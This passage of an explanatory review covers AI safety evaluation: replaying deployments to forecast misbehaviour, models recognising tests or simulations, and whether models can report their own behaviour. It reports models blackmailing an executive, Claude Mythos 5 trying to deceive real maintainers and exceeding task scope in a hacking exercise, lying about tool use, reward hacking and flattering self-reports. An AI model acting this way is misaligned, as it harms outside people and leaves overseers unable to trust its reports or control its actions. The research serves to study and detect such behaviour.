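OpenAI researchers have compared simulated and real behaviour more directly, for ordinary chat. They described an early version of their method, called production evaluations, in December 2025, and OpenAI tried it for the release of GPT-5.4. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took random ChatGPT conversations with the previous model, cut each off after a user message, and had the new model write the next answer. They used a grader model to count how often the answers showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they used the same grader to count the same kinds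 of misbehaviour in real conversations with the new model.

The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 answers. In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search.

| Behaviour | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
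| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The replay correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that fabricated facts and calculator hacking would become less common, but both became more common, and the forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues finalized these forecasts before looking at the observed rates, although they improved the method after the model's release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

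Forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A harder test is to compare the replay's forecast with one that assumes no change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replay's forecast was better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

Williams and colleagues point out that the replay beat the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These categories matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before a release which ones they will be. Looking only at them also favours the replay, because the no-change forecast is wrong by at least that factor in all of them.

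The replay predicted changes better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Three of the six cases that the difficult prompts got wrong involved extremist content. Those prompts never elicited such content from any of the models, so they could not show a change.

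To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast/observed = (forecast/self-replay) × (self-replay/observed)

The first ratio measures the effect of using conversations from the older model, and the second measures the effect of differences between the replay and the real product. These effects can partly cancel. If the forecast is 10, the self-replay gives 20 and the observed rate is 15, the first ratio is ½ and the second is 4/3, so the forecast is too low by a factor of only 1.5. For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from the second effect. Without it, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

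These results also show the limits of discrimination tests, because replays can look about as natural as real conversations and still give a badly wrong rate for a particular behaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of its real conversations and 5.1% of its replayed ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of the records from ordinary tests.

OpenAI estimates that the method cannot measure behaviours that occur less than about once in 200,000 messages. It works best with recent private conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that errors with WildChat were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected to agents' work, such as misreporting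 completed tasks. Most WildChat conversations are short and few involve tools, so they give a model little opportunity for such behaviour.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

An agent's work is harder to replay because it may depend on hundreds of responses from tools. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools, using about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge comparing a real record with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The rate rose to 49.5% when the simulator could consult the original record, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

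Replaying GPT-5.4's coding tasks with GPT-5.4 gave rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. This tests the simulator directly, but on a model already in use. For coding tasks with the next model, GPT-5.5, Williams and colleagues report only forecasts. OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in chat, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that later changes to the method made a fair check impossible.

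For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI compared the new model's replay rates with the old model's replay rates instead of its observed rates. If the replay halves the measured rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. The ratio will be wrong if the replay affects one model more than the other, which might happen if only one of them tends to misuse a tool that the replay simulates badly.

OpenAI used the same kind of comparison for Astra in September 2026, with 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's replays and 73 of Sol's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI published this forecast on the day it released Astra, without rates from later use to check it against.

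The estimated improvement from Sol to Astra depends heavily on the environment. On very difficult hacking tasks with a forbidden shortcut, the rate of serious attempts to use the shortcut fell from 55.4% to zero. In the simulated workplaces with the approval policy, harmful outcomes fell by a factor of 2.7, and in the replayed coding tasks, serious misbehaviour fell by a factor of 2.1. Astra did better in all three environments, but a developer who relied only on the hacking tasks would have expected the problem to disappear.

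## What does it show when a system says its situation is a test?

A model may behave differently in an environment just because it recognises that the environment is artificial. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. Simulation awareness is its recognition or belief that its surroundings, tools or the people it deals with are simulated.

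If a model behaves well because it thinks someone is checking, the test will show less misconduct than real use would, but if it behaves worse because nothing real seems to be at stake, the test will show more.

A model can know that it is being tested and still be wrong about what the test covers. The instructions for a hacking exercise usually say that it is an exercise, so the model knows that someone is testing its skill. But it may not suspect that the test also checks whether it follows the rules, and it may be wrong about which of the machines it can reach are part of the exercise.

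Researchers usually detect that a model is aware of being tested by reading the reasoning that many models write before they answer. But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) stresses that recognising a test, saying so and acting on it are different. According to Transformer's news article *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, tools that read internal states suggested that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts without writing this down.

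### Does a stated belief change behaviour?

In 2025, Anthropic researchers gave models control of a fictional company's email, where the models could read that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it said the situation was a test.

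The researchers did not decide which runs would mention a test, so something other than the model's belief that it was being tested could have influenced both the statement and the better behaviour. Suppose a model starts cautiously in half its runs and hastily in the other half. Cautious runs mention a test 80% of the time and end in blackmail 5% of the time, while for hasty runs the figures are 10% and 70%. Within each kind of run, mentioning a test has no effect on the rate of blackmail. Yet across all runs, blackmail occurs in 12% of those that mention a test and 58% of those that don't.

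A model may also settle on a plan first and then describe its situation to fit the plan.

Researchers can isolate the effect of a model's statement that it is being tested by inserting the statement into the model's reasoning or deleting it, then letting the model continue. The results are mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports two studies in which reasoning about being tested changed behavior. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that it made models less likely to take covert actions, and Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found that it made one model, Kimi K2.5, refuse more requests on a safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that it had little effect on how open-weight reasoning models behaved on benchmarks.

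These findings may all be correct, since they concern different models and behaviours. The method is also limited, because a model may ignore an inserted sentence that does not follow from its own reasoning, and deleting the sentence "this is a test" may not remove the model's recognition that it is being tested.

Other work suggests that recognising a test can affect a model's behaviour even when the model does not mention it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which Abdelnabi and Salem altered models' internal representation of being tested. This changed safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change depended on the model. In another study, Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on invented documents about how evaluations are designed, and the models then scored as safer without writing anything about being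 tested. If a model's behaviour changes little when it says it is being tested, that is therefore weak evidence that recognising the test has little effect.

Some evaluators do not draw conclusions from a test that the model appears to recognise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Jerry Kaplan, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason.

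### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well models could hack simulated computer networks. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. Those 17 occurred in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to deceive software maintainers outside the exercise into accepting a harmful change to their software. They did not accept it, and AISI found no resulting harm.

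Mythos 5 had called these people "personas" and said they were simulated. If it believed this, it had made a dangerous factual mistake, and better evidence should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*.

1. They took the summary that replaces an agent's earlier record when a task becomes too long, from just before one of the harmful actions. They changed misleading words such as "personas" to neutral ones.
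2. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the task had never named this person, and that the consequences would fall on real people.
3. They let the model continue the task from each edited summary, with simulated tools and no internet access. Separately, they asked it direct questions, such as whether continuing would harm a real person.

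With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that continuing would be harmful and outside the scope of the task, but its behaviour did not change. Even with all 16, it continued in all 25 runs, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 89%. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack the maintainers, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The instruction therefore had a much larger effect on its behaviour than the clarifications did, though it did not work every time.

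This experiment is more informative than the comparison of blackmail rates because the researchers controlled the evidence. It shows that correcting the model's answers was not enough to change what it did. But a model's answer to a question may not reveal what it considers while it works, just as someone who can state the speed limit when asked may not think about it while driving. Across the models that continued, the share of runs containing any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11% to 57%. In many runs, then, the model may never have considered the harm, rather than weighing it and dismissing it.

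Other models besides Mythos 5 also had a gap between their answers and their behaviour. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued in situations where they said continuing would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never continued. But when the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 had a clear gap, so the size of the gap depends partly on how the question is worded.

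### Beliefs about reality and beliefs about permission

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents in which its models had broken into real systems during hacking exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Anthropic's researchers edited the records of three incidents and let the models continue from the edited versions.

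In one of these incidents, Mythos 5 had again described real systems as simulated. At one decision point, it said the target might be real in about 11% of continuations. Adding signs that the internet was real raised this to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. Adding one explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the original route, although in 22% of runs it then looked for a simulated alternative.

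A stated belief had a large effect on what an internal research model did. Near the end of its incident, the model recognised a real company and stopped. When the researchers replayed that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never when the statement was that the internet was simulated.

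Claude Opus 4.7 had a different misconception. When asked during its attack, it said 89% of the time that the target was a real company, but 75% of the time it also said that it had permission. A record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed how often it acted against the company's system (69% before and 67% after). A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases it only read data. Its belief that it had permission seems to have mattered, and a test that recorded only whether it thought the target was real would have missed that.

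### The case for motivated reasoning

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", favouring conclusions that would let it finish the task acceptably, regardless of the evidence.

They base this partly on its explanations. When they asked models whether the maintainer was real, they found 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid. The most common was that the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, so its maintainer must be an AI agent, but human programmers use such assistants too. Another was that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. All the invalid justifications favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than any other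 model, including less capable models from Anthropic, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

The bad arguments all pointed the same way, but this is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. The maintainer was real, so there were good arguments for that conclusion and mostly bad ones against it. Even an unbiased model would probably have made most of its bad arguments when it reached the wrong answer.

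As the attack went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, even with all 16 clarifications in place. This change is harder to explain as an ordinary mistake, because new evidence probably did not cause it. Another language model examined the tool results from these 25 runs and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only 1.

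Anthropic found a similar pattern in the incident it studied. When its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only about 1% of them as real. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often (27% of the time instead of 13%) when the researchers described their question as a private note that its operators would not read.

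There are other possible explanations. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are unsure. That bias would not come from the goal of finishing the task. Mythos 5 may also tend to carry on with whatever it is already doing. When the researchers reminded it which systems were in scope, it stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% if it had taken three more turns. AISI's edited summaries still contained a list of next steps, which may also have encouraged it to carry on.

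These explanations are compatible, and the experiments do not show how much each contributes. Järviniemi and colleagues call their evidence about the cause indirect because they lack information about how Anthropic trained the model. They studied only hacking exercises and relied heavily on the models' written reasoning and answers, which they had no clear way to verify.

Another limitation is that the replays were simulated, so a model that said so was partly right. In 9% of the replays, Mythos 5 considered whether its tool results were simulated. This low rate suggests that such suspicion had little effect on its results. GPT-6 Astra suspected simulation so often that the researchers left the model out of the main analysis.

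A model's mistaken claim that it is in a simulation can also mislead anyone who supervises it by reading its reasoning. Anthropic tested a monitoring program on the record of its Mythos 5 incident. The program flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it could not, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. In July, Anthropic itself had said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. It later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on the models' own statements.

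### One hundred simulated scenarios

To find out how common such behaviour is, Järviniemi and colleagues created 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each named a permitted target and started with a summary of failed attempts to reach it. They counted how often models went through several stages of unsanctioned activity, ending with an attempt to attack an outsider.

| Model | Runs that reached the last stage | Main reason for not going further in other runs |
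|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had a rate of zero, but the result for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring. Opus 5.5 mainly gave the limits of the task or the harm as its reason for stopping, while GPT-5.5 mainly wrote about practical difficulties and might have gone further if the attack had been easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of space for its long reasoning in 153 of 200 runs.

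Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models. Astra was right, so its 32% is poor evidence of how often it would attack real outsiders. But its attacks went beyond what its instructions allowed, which is good evidence that it sometimes ignores the stated limits of a task.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even if the model says its environment is simulated. One reason is that models also say this during real work. OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. If a model called its environment simulated in 0.76% of a million real tasks and in 89% of 10,000 tests, it would do so 7,600 times during real work and 8,900 times during tests, so almost half of these statements would be false. A developer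 who dismissed misconduct whenever a model made this claim would also dismiss some misconduct during real work.

### Better alignment or better recognition of tests?

The newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility much more often that the exercise was a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time. The newer models' better results may reflect better behavior in general or a greater ability to recognize tests and behave well in them.

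As a rough calculation, suppose Mythos 5 never attacks when it recognises a test of alignment. It must then have attacked in about 61% of the runs where it did not recognise one. A newer model with the same inclination would have to recognise the test in about 98% of its runs for recognition alone to bring its overall attack rate down to 1%. If it recognised the test in 80% of runs, its rate would be about 12%, and something else would have to explain the rest of the drop to 1%.

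The calculation assumes that models recognise the test equally often in all runs. They may recognise it more often in runs that would otherwise have ended in an attack, since a tempting opportunity to break the rules is a sign of a test. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so removing the runs that do mention it would not settle the question.

Anthropic's own simulations give some evidence that behaviour improved. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The rates for the newer models are much higher than AISI's, probably in part because Anthropic counted more kinds of action and its simulator tried to provoke harmful ones. The newer models took such actions only when they said that the environment was simulated. They concluded this less often than Mythos 5, and were also less likely to act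 harmfully when they did. The improvement therefore cannot be due only to the newer models believing less often that they were in a simulation, although they may still have suspected that someone was testing their alignment.

Anthropic also compared the released model with another trained from the same partly trained version of Mythos 5. The other model had received more training on tasks that rewarded respecting limits, such as impossible tasks where the right response was to give up. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1 and the other about 2.8. This suggests that the additional training helped, but Anthropic measured both scores in simulated scenarios, so the training may also have made the model better at recognising simulations.

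## Can a system predict and explain its own behaviour?

If a model could accurately predict its own behaviour, developers could ask it about situations too dangerous or expensive to test. Its answer, or self-report, would be the stand-in, and its real behaviour would be the target. In replays of the July 2026 incident, however, several models continued with actions they had described as harmful to real people, which is one reason for caution. Those replays covered only hacking exercises, but other researchers have compared self-reports with behaviour much more widely.

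### Three ways a self-report can fail

A model's self-report can be wrong because the model lacks access to the fact, repeats a plausible general story, or misreports to serve some goal. Similarly, a driver asked how often they speed on country roads may not know because they rarely look at the speedometer, may describe what drivers generally do, or may give a low figure because the person asking works for their insurer.

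Comparing the answer with a record of the behaviour can show that it is wrong, but not why. Each explanation needs its own test.

- Lack of access. Researchers can change the fact inside the model and see whether the report changes too. They can also search the model's internal states for the information. If they find it there but not in the report, the model has the information but does not put it into words.
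- A general story. Researchers can check whether the answer describes other models just as well, or whether another model could have given it. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) does this for temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. One model writes a sentence and judges its own temperature, and other models judge it from the prompt and the sentence alone. If they are right equally often, the first model may simply have read its own sentence.
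- Misreporting. Researchers can change what the model stands to gain from an answer, or let it answer without admitting anything. If the report then becomes more accurate, the model was probably withholding something.

These failures can also occur together, since a driver who doesn't know may pick the more flattering guess.

### Comparing predictions with measured behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' predictions about themselves with their measured behaviour in nine evaluations. These covered demographic bias, general knowledge, giving in to a user who is wrong, reward hacking, misuse of tools under pressure, lying under pressure, two behaviours of an airline customer-service agent, and the fictional-company email scenarios in which models had blackmailed an executive. They tested six small or medium-sized models, plus three frontier models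 both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test of giving in, a condition is a school or university subject, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer in that subject when the user objects. Blandfort and Pawar asked the model to predict its rate in each condition, then calculated the correlation between predicted and measured rates. The correlation shows whether the model predicts higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more often, even if all its predictions are too low. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, which doesn't distinguish between them, so it scored zero.

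Even a perfect predictor would not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates include random error. Suppose a model gives in on 30% of questions in a typical subject, and its true rates have a standard deviation of 0.15 across subjects. Measuring each rate with 20 questions adds random error with a standard deviation of about √(0.3 × 0.7/20) = 0.10. The reliability, which is the share of the measured variation that comes from true differences between subjects, is then 0.0225/(0.0225 + 0.0105), or about 0.68. The expected correlation for a perfect predictor is the square root of this, about 0.83, and is called the noise ceiling. A correlation of 0.4 would be about half of this ceiling.

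Blandfort and Pawar excluded 15 of the 108 combinations of model and evaluation because either reliability was below 0.5 or the model never misbehaved in any condition. Several frontier models were excluded from the agentic tests because they never misbehaved, so the study provides little evidence on whether the best-behaved models can predict their rare failures.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation with measured rates |
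|---|---|
| Description of the situation, question about the model itself | 0.04 |
| Same description, question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same record, read by Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.28 |
| Exact test items, question about the model itself | 0.24 |
| Exact test items, question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| Exact test items, average of other models' predictions about themselves | 0.35 |
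| The model's behaviour in newly generated scenarios | 0.14 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models predicted their own behaviour better when shown the exact test items. With the items shown, asking about "capable AI agents in general" worked at least as well as asking about the model itself, and the difference of about 0.03 could be due to chance. The average of other models' predictions did better still, though the comparison slightly favours it because averaging removes some errors. In a fairer test that used one model's predictions at a time, the predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with that model's own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. The predictions therefore seem to come mainly from a general idea of how AI assistants behave.

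The method in the last row of the table requires results from other models on the same test, so developers can't always use it. It also works only where models resemble each other. If *r* is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and *c* is the noise ceiling, then 1 − (*r*/*c*)² estimates how much of the reliable variation is specific to that model. For example, if *r* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.8, the share is three-quarters. Blandfort and Pawar found a share of about 0.04 for general knowledge, where all models find the same subjects hard, so a model had almost nothing individual to report. For an airline agent breaking company rules, the share was about 0.97. A model with self-knowledge could have stood out there, but predictions from the test items reached only 0.11. However, the model saw only the start of each conversation, so it may have failed because a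 long exchange is hard to foresee.

The predictions were partly specific to the model. After controlling for other models' behaviour, the answers based on test items still correlated at 0.12 with the model's own behaviour. Some of that correlation could come from reading the items well rather than from self-knowledge. Frontier models did not describe themselves detectably better than small ones, but the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

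### The flattering bias

Models clearly gave more favourable estimates for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate means harmful behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar found that models given a description estimated their own rates 15 percentage points lower than the rates for agents in general. The gap was 9 points when models were given the exact items. For general knowledge, where a high rate is good, they estimated their own rates higher.

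Some of this may be misreporting. One Gemini model predicted an average reward hacking rate of 75% when the description of the behaviour was vague, but 0% when the description explained that it meant choosing a wrong answer for points.

But the wording of the questions offers a more innocent explanation for part of the bias. "Would you do this?" can sound like a question about principles, to which "I would not" is a natural answer, while "How many AI agents out of 100 would do this?" calls for an estimate. Seventy-two per cent of individual answers to the first kind of question were exactly zero, compared with 49% for the second.

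Blandfort and Pawar also tried a technique that survey researchers use for embarrassing questions. They gave models a list of behaviours and asked only how many the model would do, so that it never had to report any particular one. Comparing the counts for lists with and without the sensitive behaviour gives an estimate of how often the model does it. Across six small models and four evaluations, these estimates did not correlate with real behaviour. If the models had known their true rates and only hidden them, this method should have recovered some of that knowledge. The bias therefore seems to lower the answers, while the lack of self-knowledge explains why the models cannot rank the conditions. Blandfort and Pawar accept that a model that misreports consistently under every form of questioning would give the same results.

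A developer should not be reassured when a model says "I would never do that." The model's answer about what AI agents in general would do predicts its behaviour about as well as its answer about itself, and is less biased.

### Watching the model instead of asking it

An alternative is to observe the model in new scenarios. Blandfort and Pawar had GPT-5.5 generate scenarios from the same descriptions and measured each model's behaviour in them. This was the most expensive method in the study, but its average correlation with the real evaluations was only 0.14.

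It did much better on the blackmail evaluation, which also includes scenarios about leaking secrets and letting a person die. The correlation there was 0.56, compared with 0.30 for other models' behaviour and 0.19 for self-report. It fell to 0.27 when GPT-5.5 could see the real test prompts, because the scenarios it generated copied the form of the originals, with an inbox full of emails, but rarely recreated the pressure that led to misconduct. Models behaved well in nearly all the copies of the scenario in which a person dies, although some misbehaved up to 85% of the time in the original. When GPT-5.5 had only a short description, it wrote scenarios that went straight to the decision.

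The scenarios that looked most like the target were therefore the worse match. But this is one evaluation out of nine, and nothing in the study would let a developer predict that generated scenarios would work for blackmail and fail for reward hacking, where the correlation was −0.15.

### Predicting a single answer

Models have done better on narrower questions. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict simple properties of their own answers. For example, a model might be given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and have to predict the second character of the word it would add. If it would add "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". The model had to answer immediately, without writing out its reasoning.

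To test whether the model had any special access to itself, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time on new tasks, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's answers 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also had an advantage on its own answers, predicting them 49.4% of the time compared with Llama's 36.6%. More training examples did not close the gap.

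GPT-4o was then trained on answers from a Claude model, which changed its behaviour, but it was told nothing about the change. Where its answers had changed, its predictions of them matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%. If it had relied on a memorised description of its earlier behaviour, its predictions would have matched the old answers more often than the new ones.

These results are good evidence that a model can sometimes use information about itself that an outsider lacks. Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out how it would respond to the prompt, then reports the property it was asked about. This would explain why it failed to predict the main character of a story it would write, since it cannot compose a whole story in one step. The advantage also disappeared when the models predicted a broader tendency, whether Llama would change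 its answer under pressure from a user. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

People show a similar difference. Someone can tell you what they would order from a menu by imagining the choice, but they would need to have kept count to tell you how often they ordered fish last year. Blandfort and Pawar tested how the kind of training Binder and colleagues devised affects both abilities in models. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting single answers rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its self-reports and its measured rates of behaviour barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed the same pattern.

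One hypothesis is that a single answer exists in the model's internal states when it responds, so training only has to connect it to words, whereas a rate across hundreds of situations does not exist in any one response. This is plausible but probably incomplete, because models that saw the exact test items made a separate prediction for each one and still did poorly.

### Training on a model's own record

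Since a rate can't be looked up, developers might try to teach it. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on measured records of how they answered groups of questions. All four became better at predicting the quantity they were trained on. The correlation for DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from −0.17 to 0.72.

Training a model to report its own behaviour changes the same parameters that produce that behaviour. Suppose a model says yes to 80 out of 100 questions, and training teaches it to report "80". If the training also lowers its real rate to 60, the report is wrong. Retraining it on the new figure could move the behaviour again, so developers would have to continue until the report and the behaviour agreed. In the experiment, the trained quantity, which lies between −1 and 1, shifted by an average of 0.27 in Llama but only 0.05 in Gemma.

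The training can also make self-knowledge appear to grow when it has not. On the demographic bias test, the correlation between Llama's self-report and its behaviour rose by 0.22. But training had also made Llama more typical, so the average behaviour of other models became a better predictor of Llama's, by 0.13. Only the remaining 0.09 might reflect self-knowledge. The tests of general knowledge and of giving in to users showed no consistent gain.

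Asking a model about its internal state can change that state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate states such as happiness and interest from 0 to 9 during conversations, and measured the corresponding internal states before and after the question. Where ratings followed the internal measure at all, the measurement taken before the question explained about 2% of the variation in ratings, and the one taken after explained 14%. A question about the length of the last reply disturbed the internal states just as much. A rating can therefore depend on a real internal state without describing the state that existed before the question.

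### Detecting changes inside the model

The most direct way to test whether a model has access to its own internal states is to put a known fact into it and ask about it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, recorded how a Claude model's internal states differed between text in capital letters and ordinary text. He added this difference to the model's states during an unrelated conversation and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The model said it did and connected the thought with loudness or shouting.

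Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named injected concepts in about 20% of trials at the best settings. They reported an injection at the start of the reply, before they had written anything that could have revealed it. Because the models also had to name the concept, the successes are less likely to be explained by the injection just making them more inclined to say yes. Lindsey warns that further details in the models' reports, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense", may be invented.

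In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked about the word, the model called it an accident. But when he had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier internal states, it accepted the word as intended. The model's report therefore depended on those states, so changing them could make the report false.

A model can deny having information that its internal layers contain. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model usually denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its middle layers contained clear signs of the injection. These signs faded towards the output. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage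 points.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a more negative result for eight models of up to 15 billion parameters. Their answers were no better than guessing at distinguishing real changes to their computation from sham trials. Yet in the two models where Ferrara calibrated the strength of the changes, a simple statistical classifier that read the internal states detected the changes with 75% and 96% accuracy. A model that Ferrara trained for the task correctly identified all 100 changes and all 100 shams in a new test. The untrained models therefore had the information but did not report it. One of them always gave the same yes-or-no answer but stated lower confidence after a real change.

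### Accurate reports and their internal signatures

Training can also produce accurate reports without teaching the model what to report. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for 100 fictional characters. Each character had random preferences, such as how much weight Gregor Samsa gives to the noise and price of a washing machine. The training data contained only the choices. Because the preferences were random, the model could not describe them correctly by repeating what people usually want.

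Early in training, the model's choices already followed the preferences well (a correlation of 0.82), but its descriptions of those preferences matched its choices poorly (0.25). Later in training, the figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83. Atkinson and colleagues then made 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose equally well, but only one described its preferences accurately. For each model, they estimated which parts of the trained weights mattered for choosing and which mattered for describing. The similarity between these two patterns of weights averaged 0.34 in the models that described their preferences accurately and 0.08 in the others.

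This suggests that accurate reporters tend to use the same internal mechanisms for both tasks, as we would expect if the report comes from the preference itself. But the scores overlap too much to classify an individual model. An accurate reporter with a low score might have learned a separate description of its preferences that happens to be right, and that description could become wrong if the preferences changed. The preferences were also much simpler than, say, a tendency to deceive under pressure.

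Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to report internal facts that researchers can check exactly, such as which of a layer's 256 subnetworks, or "experts", the model ranked highest for a particular word. A random guess would rarely be right. The models learned to answer such questions without losing other abilities. Geiping argues that the correct answers must come from the current version of the model throughout training. Labels from an earlier version would describe states that no longer exist, and the model could only learn to infer them from the text. Blandfort and Pawar had the same problem with records of behaviour.

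In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) point out that a model asked about itself tends to answer that it is helpful and harmless. To reveal hidden behaviours, they train a small add-on that keeps the internal pattern of the learned behaviour active while the model answers. It detected all seven behaviours they had planted, such as switching to French after a secret code. An earlier add-on, trained on other models, missed some of these and confidently described behaviours the model did not have. The new add-on needs the data that taught the model its behaviour, so it suits a developer checking a recent round of training better than an outside auditor.

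### Explaining a method

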